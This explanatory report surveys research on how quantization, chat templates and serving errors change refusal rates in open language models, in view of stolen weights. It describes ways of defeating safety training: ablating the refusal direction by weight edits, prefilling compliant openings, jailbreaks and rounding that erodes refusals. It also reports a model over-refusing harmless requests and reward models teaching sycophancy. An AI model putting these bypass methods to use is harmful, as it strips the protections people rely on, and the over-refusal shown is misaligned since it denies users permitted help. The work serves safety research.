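# How Quantization, Chat Templates and Serving Errors Weaken the Safety of AI Models, and What This Means for Stolen Weights

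## From stored weights to a working assistant

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it produces whole replies by repeating this step. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that hold what it has learned and, together with its architecture, determine its output. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Others publish theirs, and most research on how safety works inside a model uses published models, usually small ones.

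To turn stored weights into a working assistant, an operator needs a serving stack, meaning all the software that runs the model for users, from the code that formats prompts to the filters that check replies. Developers test a model's safety with one stack, one number format and one set of settings, but other people then run the same weights differently. They may quantize the weights, storing each number with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They may also format the conversation wrongly or use faulty software. Any of these changes can alter how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A thief who steals the weights without the surrounding software faces all of them at once.

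### One message through the model

When a user types a question into a chat window, software applies a chat template before passing it to the model. The template puts the conversation into the exact format the model saw in training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical pattern: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Many operators also put a system prompt in front, with standing instructions that may include safety rules. Both the template and the system prompt are text outside the weights. Open models generally ship with the template as a small file in the same folder, but other programs can ignore it.

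A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The turn markers, called special tokens, have reserved numbers. The vocabulary is also stored in a file separate from the weights, but the weights contain an embedding, a long list of values, for every entry in it.

The embedding is the starting state of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer of the model reads and adds to. In simplified form, a layer does this to the stream x of the token at position i:

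x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁ … xᵢ), then xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token by itself. The values computed along the way are the model's activations. Many recent models replace the single MLP with a bank of "experts" and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) describes this design. The matrices inside these parts make up most of the weights. Chips do the multiplication using code written for them, and the result depends slightly on the number format. Researchers usually take a 16-bit format (BF16 or FP16) as their baseline and call it full precision. But OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B in a 4-bit format, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026) expanded it to BF16 before studying its activations in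 *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*.

For each new token, attention uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The software stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache is working memory, separate from the weights, and the operator chooses its number format.

After the last layer, one more matrix from the weights turns the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax, a standard formula that uses no weights, turns these scores into probabilities. Ordinary software called a sampler then picks one token. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random under settings such as temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens are picked. The sampler's choice is added to the sequence, and the whole pass repeats until the model produces a token that means stop.

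Software must then parse the reply. Reasoning models write their thinking before the answer and surround it with control tokens, which the software uses to separate the two. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, split replies this way and judged only the final answer. Finally, an operator can pass the prompt, the reply or both to a guardrail classifier, a separate model with its own weights that labels text as harmful or harmless.

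### What safety training changes

Safety training changes the weights and nothing else on this path. It starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text and will often continue a harmful request as it would any other. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the common recipe, which is supervised fine-tuning on good example conversations, followed by preference learning. The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained further to produce replies that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains on the comparisons without a reward model.

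None of this deletes what the base model learned. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, argues that safety training makes a model more likely to refuse but does not remove its ability to produce harmful content.

Evidence is mixed on whether refusals depend on a small, identifiable set of weights. Chen and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter models before and after safety training and picked out the roughly 20,000 neurons whose activity had changed most, between 3% and 6% of the total. Copying those neurons' activity from the safety-trained version into the earlier one restored over 90% of the safety gain. This suggests a compact safety module, but Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, give reason for doubt. They ran each of four other methods for locating safety in the weights on ten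 different sets of harmful requests. If a safety region is real, a method should find the same region with every set. They could not reproduce one method at all, and for the rest the overlap mostly lay between 0.28 and 0.72, where 1 means identical regions. The overlap dropped further when they excluded weights that also serve ordinary tasks. An operator who hopes to protect safety by leaving certain weights unrounded does not yet have a reliable way to identify them.

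### How researchers count refusals

Evaluators usually send a model a fixed list of requests and label the replies. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it fulfils, whether the requests are plain or use a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the model's safety training. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests.

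In a hypothetical test of 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a model at full precision declines 180 of the harmful ones, a refusal rate of 90%. After quantization it declines 164, or 82%, a fall of 8 percentage points, or about 9% in relative terms. The quantized model fulfils 30 of the remaining 36 harmful requests and answers 6 with nonsense, so its attack success rate is 15%, not 18%. If it also declines 6 of the harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 6%.

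A damaged model can respond to a harmful request with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. Marbut and colleagues labelled such replies separately, as "non-response". Other studies do not, and they also classify replies in different ways. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and ran a separate classifier for harmful content, while Ri and colleagues took a vote among four classifiers. Rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, and changes within one study are more reliable.

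### The first few tokens

Refusals tend to open in the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. This suggests that a base model can already complete a refusal but rarely starts one without help.

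Safety training appears to exploit this. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models throughout harmful answers, and found large differences at the first few tokens and small ones afterwards. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the rate at which safety-trained models produced harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

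*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety training mostly changes the opening of a response. Training moves the weights most where the model's predictions are poor. Suppose that once a refusal is under way, the base model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient of the prediction at that position, which sets how far training can move it, is then smaller than a constant times √(2ε). The gradient shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1, so nearly all the learning happens at the opening. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose after the first tokens, but only to around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealized version of what happens.

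Later tests have mostly confirmed the finding. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 tokens of a harmful answer were enough to cut refusal rates on one benchmark from about 100% to below 10% in recent open models, including gpt-oss. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow alignment as normal in current models. But shallow alignment is not inevitable, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) found that changing the order of a model's training examples made its suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100.

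In reasoning models, the first tokens belong to the thinking rather than the answer. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first thinking token of four open reasoning models. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, scoring 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The word at that position predicted far less, so the signal was in the activations. After the first fifth of the thinking, the outcome rarely changed. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced the first thinking token in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Using a safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut the attack success rate from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the other.

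If a reply depends so heavily on one position, a small numerical disturbance there could in principle change all of it. Testing whether rounding errors do this requires experiments on quantized models.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues went looking for refusal in the activations themselves. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a vector for every layer and position, and they kept whichever worked best on held-out examples. With r̂ for that vector scaled to length one, they removed it from every activation x:

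x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

This subtracts the part of x that points along r̂. The models then refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding the vector increased refusals, and one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The removal can also be made permanent by editing the weights, which costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Arditi and colleagues warned that larger and proprietary models might differ, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

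The claim that a single direction controls refusal has not held up well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that act independently, and whole cones of directions that all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests, ranging from dangerous to incomplete, and found that each had its own direction. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions raised refusal and over-refusal together in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Minionese* (2026), distinguished a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the internal signal of harm remains.

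Models also differ in how much their refusals depend on a single direction. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, removing that direction cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The method has also worked on mixture-of-experts models, which have several MLPs per layer. Marbut and colleagues tested three of these, including GPT-OSS-20B, and reached attack success rates of 65% or more in each using one direction.

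The weaker claim that a small part of the activation space has a great deal of control over refusal in many open models is still well supported. Reblitz-Richardson found that, in all four models studied, the decision whether to refuse forms at the control token where the chat template ends and the reply begins. An operator who gets the template wrong therefore disturbs the tokens where this decision forms.

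### Three kinds of safety

Most of the research focuses on whether models refuse misuse, because refusals are easy to count. Developers also train models for wider conduct, such as honesty and staying within instructions, though this training can go wrong. *Latent Personality Alignment*, another 2026 paper, notes that reward models built on subjective judgments can teach sycophancy, which is agreeing with users whatever the truth. Refusal and wider conduct are partly linked, but a refusal test cannot replace a test of conduct. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, most benchmark scores barely moved, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, consistently dropped. Removing it cut accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60% in Reblitz-Richardson's Llama model but did no such damage in OLMo.

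Safeguards outside the model include guardrail classifiers, system prompts and any account monitoring a company does. They can work when the model fails to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-IT the first 500 tokens of harmful answers, it refused to continue in 0.4% of cases on one benchmark, while Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, flagged 94.6%. The classifier also flagged 13.2% of the ordinary exam questions in MMLU. System prompts are less reliable. After Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B to stop it refusing, it fulfilled 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

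A copy of a model's weights keeps the refusals and other behavior the model learned in training, but it doesn't include the separate classifiers or monitoring. It is unclear how much of that training still works when the weights run at lower numerical precision, with a different chat template or sampling settings, or on unfamiliar chips. It is also unclear which of the outside safeguards anyone will rebuild.

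## Rounding the weights and what it does to refusal rates

Operators quantize a model mainly to save memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 39 gigabytes at 4.5 bits, so it fits on one data-center chip or two large consumer graphics cards. Quantized weights also move faster from memory to the processor, which often speeds up replies. However, quantization introduces a rounding error into nearly every weight.

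### How rounding works

The simplest method is called round-to-nearest. The software takes a group of weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and spreads 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels between them, where b is the number of bits. The gap between neighboring levels is the scale, s, and the smallest weight serves as the offset:

s = (w_max − w_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The software then stores each weight w as q, the number of its nearest level, and turns q back into an approximate weight ŵ when the model runs:

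q = round((w − w_min) / s), and ŵ = w_min + s·q

Four bits give 16 levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the scale, or step between levels, is 1.5/15 = 0.1. A weight of 0.44 lies 12.4 steps above the bottom, so the software stores 12 and later reads it back as 0.4. If another weight in the group is 6.7, the same 16 levels have to cover a range of 7.5, and the step grows to 0.5. The weight of 0.44 now lies 2.48 steps up and comes back as 0.2, so the outlier has raised its error from 0.04 to 0.24.

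Small groups limit this damage because an outlier affects only its own group. But each group needs its own scale and offset. At 16 bits each, these add half a bit per weight in groups of 64, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 raise this to 5. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) gives the same figures for mlx-lm, a program that runs models on Apple computers.

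Most of the builds in this section quantize only the weights. The software expands the weights to 16 bits just before each multiplication, so the activations keep their usual format. LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, also rounds the activations.

### What each method tries to preserve

Round-to-nearest keeps each weight as close as possible to its original value. This doesn't necessarily keep the layer's output close, since an error changes the output more when the weight multiplies large activations. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods, therefore begin by running sample text, called calibration data, through the model.

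GPTQ is designed to preserve the output of each layer. If W is a layer's weight matrix and X holds the activations that the calibration text produces, GPTQ chooses a rounded matrix Ŵ that keeps ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. It rounds W one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel some of the error so far. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) reduces the relative rounding error of the weights that multiply the largest activations. It scales these weights up before rounding and scales the matching activations down by the same factor, which keeps the product the same but makes the rounding error smaller relative to the weight.

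Neither procedure measures refusal. If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, nothing in the method protects the activations that such requests produce. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluated safety across calibration datasets as well as methods.

GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and by Ollama, which builds on it. Its "k-quants" round weights in blocks, each with its own scale. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) explains that the name of a level refers to a fixed mix of number types rather than a single bit width. Q4_K_M, for example, stores most matrices at roughly 4 bits and some more sensitive ones at about 6. In the small models that Kaya converted, this came to 5.00 bits per weight, against 4.50 for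 AWQ and GPTQ. Comparisons between "4-bit" builds can therefore involve slightly different bit widths.

Other formats space their levels unevenly, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie. NF4, from the bitsandbytes library, places its 16 levels to suit weights that follow a bell curve. MXFP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, made up of a sign and one of the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses the same magnitudes but fits them more closely to the weights by giving each block of 16 a more precise scale. It also applies a further scale to the whole matrix. Recent chips can multiply numbers in MXFP4 and NVFP4 directly.

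Sometimes a build is broken. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B predicted ordinary text so badly that Kaya left it out of the analysis. *Broken on Arrival* cites earlier tests in which public 2-bit builds of Phi-3, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B were unusable. The testers could not tell whether someone had converted the files wrongly or the models do not work at 2 bits. A difference in refusals between two files may therefore come from a faulty conversion.

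### From reassurance to mixed results

Early results were reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. It found moderate quantization mostly harmless, according to the summary in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). But the models are now old, and many other studies from that period used multiple-choice tests, in which a model picks out a good answer and never has a chance to refuse.

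*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) used open questions instead. The researchers took questions from an existing safety benchmark, kept those that GPT-4o rated as more likely than not to draw a refusal, and removed poor ones by hand, which left 1,067. A first version of the study applied four quantization methods to two models and used a third model, Gemma 2 27B, to judge whether each reply was safe. One of these methods, QUIK, leaves the most important weights unrounded. Two others, QuIP# and AQLM, replace several weights at once with an entry from a codebook, which works better at very low precision.

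| Build | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Even at 2 bits, AQLM was safer for Llama than QuIP# at 4 bits. A later version covers 66 quantized variants, and Kaya reports that no method was consistently safest there either.

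Five linguists also labelled the replies of four Llama builds. The share of safe replies fell by 11.8 points, from 90.6% for the original to 78.8% for the 2-bit QuIP# build. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points, and gibberish or endlessly repeated text rose by 5.6. So almost half of the apparent loss of safety came from the model losing the ability to answer at all.

### Builds that keep their quality and lose their refusals

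Operators often check a quantized build for quality and assume that if quality has held up, safety has too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models come from four families and have between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each was tested at up to seven GGUF levels, and there were also five AWQ and six GPTQ builds. The quality measures were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a reply with a reference text, and a coherence score. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

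Quality seems to be a poor stand-in for safety. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Each correlation comes from only a handful of builds, so the individual cases below are stronger evidence.

Kadadekar looked for builds whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points while quality had improved or dropped by no more than 2. Nine qualified, with refusal rates down by 12 to 68 points. A tenth, a 2-bit Mistral-7B, narrowly missed because its quality fell by 2.12 points. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds. The worst was the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by 16 points with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusal, so an ordinary quality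 check would catch the problem.

| Format | Builds | Quality held, refusal fell 10+ points | Largest change in judged refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The last column uses labels from a judge model, gemma3:12b, while the losses quoted above come from a separate refusal score, and the two measures sometimes differ. One Q3_K_S build is among the nine because it lost 13.6 points on the refusal score, but by the judge's labels no build of that format changed by more than 8.2 points. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses appear on both measures. No human labelled any replies, but Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them. Its labels matched the first judge's on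 89.9% of those replies, and none of the ten cases changed category.

A bigger doubt arises because Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. Ollama normally applies a chat template automatically, whereas a script that loads an AWQ or GPTQ file usually has to apply one explicitly. A difference in formatting could change both refusal and quality, and it would explain why a 1-billion-parameter model scored eight points higher after losing three quarters of its bits. Rounding alone rarely improves anything by that much. The audit does show that builds which pass a quality check can refuse far less often than the original, but it is still unclear how much of the gap between GGUF and the other two formats comes from rounding.

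### Looking for a warning sign

Direct safety tests take time, so Kadadekar looked for a faster warning sign inside the models, using four probes to compare the AWQ and GPTQ builds with their 16-bit originals. Two of the probes measured how uncertain the model was about its first token and how well its confidence matched its accuracy, but neither result was usefully related to the drop in refusals.

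A third probe measured the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified. In every quantized build, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, where 1 means the two directions are the same. Some of these builds had lost most of their refusals, so a nearly unchanged direction does not guarantee that the model still uses it. Harmful requests might move the activations less far along the direction than before, a possibility that Kadadekar leaves to later work.

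For the last probe, Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Their weights had 1.39 times as much rounding error as those of other neurons, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the ratio was about the same in builds that kept their refusals and builds that lost them, so it can't be used to identify the dangerous builds.

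The wording of refusals was more informative. In the damaged builds, the usual stock openings gave way to more varied ones, and the refusals grew longer. Kadadekar combined four features into a Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI): the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. The index is a weighted sum:

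RTSI = Σ wᵢ·φᵢ(Δfᵢ)

Here Δfᵢ is the change in feature i from the original to the quantized build, φᵢ rescales the size of that change to between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is larger for features that track the loss of refusals more closely. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and 23 of the 45 quantized builds fell in that group. The index flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous builds.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff using the same 45 builds. A check that left out one build at a time gave the same result, but it kept the same features and cutoff. The index also flagged every AWQ and GPTQ build, which accounts for seven of the ten successes. The share of unique openings alone found nine of the ten, and the plain change in refusal rate found eight. To compute any of these measures, an operator has to send the build harmful requests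 and collect the replies, which they could then check directly.

### Smaller effects elsewhere

Other audits have found much smaller changes. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters on 313 forbidden requests, with the weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The share of harmful replies changed by less than 3 percentage points in every case. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 75.4% to 78.9% at 4 bits. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports that the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in the 4-bit builds of seven of nine models.

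The results from Abbas and colleagues fall in between. They gave 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used list, to eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. With NF4, refusals fell significantly in four models and rose significantly in none. The largest drop was 18.5 percentage points, in SmolLM2-1.7B, where 28.1% of the prompts changed outcome, some from refusal to compliance and some the other way. Researchers call this share the churn, and they call the net change in the refusal rate the shift. At 8 bits, only SmolLM2-1.7B changed significantly, and its refusal rate was 10.2 points higher than the original's.

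Model size cannot fully explain the disagreement, because results differ even for the same model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that a plain 4-bit format raised the share of requests Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits, and its rate of harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by more than 60 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, but by only 0.4 points in the NF4 build that Abbas and colleagues tested. The larger Qwen3-4B did change less than Qwen3-1.7B in *Jagged Robustness*, rising from 14.7% to 19.0%, perhaps because a larger model has more room to absorb errors. But the results from Abbas and colleagues show no clear trend with size, since the largest model changed most and the second largest hardly changed.

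The quantization method explains more. Agnihotri and colleagues found that AWQ lowered the share of requests that Qwen3-4B fulfilled to 11.0%, whereas the plain 4-bit format raised it. These results differ from the original model's by only 11 and 13 replies out of 300, so they are weak evidence on their own. But Kharinaev and colleagues also saw large differences between methods at the same bit width, and Kaya's tests with artificial errors of matched size suggest that the pattern of the rounding error matters as well as its size. An operator therefore can't infer much about a build's refusals from the label "4-bit" alone.

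### How the count can mislead

Some of the reported effects come from the way researchers count. Abbas and colleagues work out when this happens. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that a detector catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is then

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

If the detector's sensitivity s and specificity c are the same before and after quantization, the measured change in refusal rate equals the true change multiplied by (s + c − 1). A mediocre detector then makes the effect look smaller but cannot create or reverse it. However, if quantization changes how the model phrases its refusals, s can change too. For example, a model might refuse 80% of requests both before and after quantization. If the detector raises no false alarms but catches 90% of the original model's refusals and only 80% of the quantized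 build's, the measured rate falls from 72% to 64%. Kadadekar found that damaged builds refuse in more varied words, so this error is a realistic worry for any study that searches for stock phrases.

Such detectors can miss most refusals. Abbas and colleagues began with a common design that looks for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply. On 90 replies labelled by two people, it found only a third of the refusals. The sample deliberately included known problem cases, such as a model family that uses curly apostrophes, which the phrase list lacked. A corrected detector found 80% of refusals. With this detector, the average refusal rate fell by 4.7 percentage points at 4 bits. After adjustment to the human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points.

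Nonsense replies distort the count further. Agnihotri and colleagues flagged a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of such replies rose from 3% at 16 bits to 42% in the plain 4-bit format. One request for an insult drew a looping reply about "insinuations". The judge model still marked 77.6% of the 4-bit replies as fulfilling the request. Together these shares total 119.6%, so at least 19.6% of the replies must have been both repetitive and marked as fulfilling the request. That overlap is nearly as large as the reported rise of 21 points. Some of the repetitive replies may still contain harmful content, but the rise is poor evidence that the model became more useful to an attacker.

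The measured loss of safety also depends on the prompts. Kharinaev and colleagues tested the same builds on the full benchmark and on their harder selection. Llama's 4-bit QuIP# build lost 4.5 points of safe replies on the full benchmark and 8.6 on the harder selection, and with AWQ the losses were 0.6 and 3.6. *QuantiBias* (2026), which also found refusals intact as precision fell, offers an explanation. Suppose a model scores refusing above complying by some margin, and quantization adds random error with standard deviation σ. If every margin is at least m, the share of decisions that flip is at most Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit is 16% when m equals σ and about 0.1% when m is 3σ. Safety training gives overtly harmful requests wide margins, so refusals of borderline requests and clever jailbreaks should flip first.

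By this account, refusals of plain AdvBench requests should be among the least affected by rounding, so the losses of over 50 points in Kadadekar's audit are even stranger. Either rounding caused much larger or more damaging errors in those builds than in a typical 4-bit build, or something else went wrong. In the other audits, a working 4-bit build usually raises or lowers the refusal rate by a few points, and occasionally by 10 or more.

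### Almost nothing is known about the largest models

The largest model in the detailed results above is Gemma-2-9B. Leading commercial systems are far larger, and Kadadekar warns against applying the findings even to models with 13 billion parameters. A few studies have tested larger models but did not measure refusals. In their review of earlier work, Kharinaev and colleagues list one by Li and colleagues (2024) that included Llama-2-70B and one by Jin and colleagues (2024) that included Qwen-72B-Chat. Both used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as truthfulness and social bias.

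None of the audits discussed here compares the refusals of a frontier model at two levels of precision. Outside researchers cannot quantize weights that a company keeps secret. They could test the largest open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, but that takes expensive hardware. Kadadekar's whole project used about 150 hours of computing, some of it on a laptop.

Large models may cope better with rounding, but the evidence is mostly about quality, which was a poor guide to refusal in Kadadekar's audit. *Broken on Arrival* notes that small models trained on a lot of text suffer most at low precision, and the collapse into repetition that Agnihotri and colleagues saw at 1.7 billion parameters did not occur at 4 billion.

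Low-bit weights can be the same ones the developer tested. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to run in MXFP4 and evaluated it in that format, so its original weights are 4-bit. The risk comes from rounding weights after safety testing. When someone other than the developer rounds a frontier model this way, no one can predict from the existing audits whether refusals will rise or fall, or by how much.

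## Why the same compression weakens refusal in one model and strengthens it in another

The conflicting results have at least three possible explanations. Rounding may make a model worse at everything, including refusal. Refusal may be unusually fragile because it depends so much on the first few tokens, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding weakens it. Or the outcome may depend on the exact pattern of the rounding error, which differs between builds even when the total error is about the same size. If either of the first two explanations is right, every 4-bit build of a model should change its refusal rate in roughly the same direction, but if the third is right, two builds of the same model could change it in opposite directions.

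Kaya designed an experiment to separate these explanations. It tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, mainly with round-to-nearest quantization at 4 bits in groups of 64 weights. Kaya pre-registered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The record is in a private repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to ask to see it.

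### Changed answers and changed rates

Kaya first measured how much a model's replies vary without any important change to the model. Running the same weights twice with greedy decoding produced identical text. Kaya then stored the weights at 8 bits, which barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary replies. Even so, only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies to harmful requests, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's matched the originals word for word. A judge model changed its label from harmful to harmless, or the reverse, on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, respectively.

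There were many of these changes, but they almost cancelled out. The share of harmful replies moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and none of these shifts was distinguishable from zero.

Greedy decoding helps to explain this, because when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. At 4 bits the churn roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. But random sampling produces about as much, since two sampled runs of the original weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama. A single request that a model refuses at 16 bits and fulfils at 4 is therefore weak evidence that quantization has weakened its safety. Kaya instead looked for a shift in the overall rate and compared it with the shift in the 8-bit build.

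Tests on other tasks also found changes in both directions that largely cancel out. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, by Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), reports that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three small models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions. The models and their copies agreed about 99% of the time, and around a thousand answers per model changed in each direction. *The Vulnerability Window*, by Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), tested how quantizing reward models, which score replies, affects which of two replies they prefer. In one 1-billion-parameter model, 119 of 2,985 preferences changed, but 60 of these were new mistakes and 59 were corrections, so accuracy hardly changed.

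Churn still matters to anyone who relies on particular answers. Even if a developer has confirmed that a model declines a specific dangerous request, a quantized copy with the same overall refusal rate may answer it.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested refusal in two settings. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 harmful requests along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue from there. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed. In the "free start", the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

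With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies rose from 18.0% at full precision to 24.2% at 4 bits. Llama's rate did not change, and Qwen3-4B's fell by a negligible 1.6 points. With a free start, Llama fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. Neither Qwen model's rate changed significantly.

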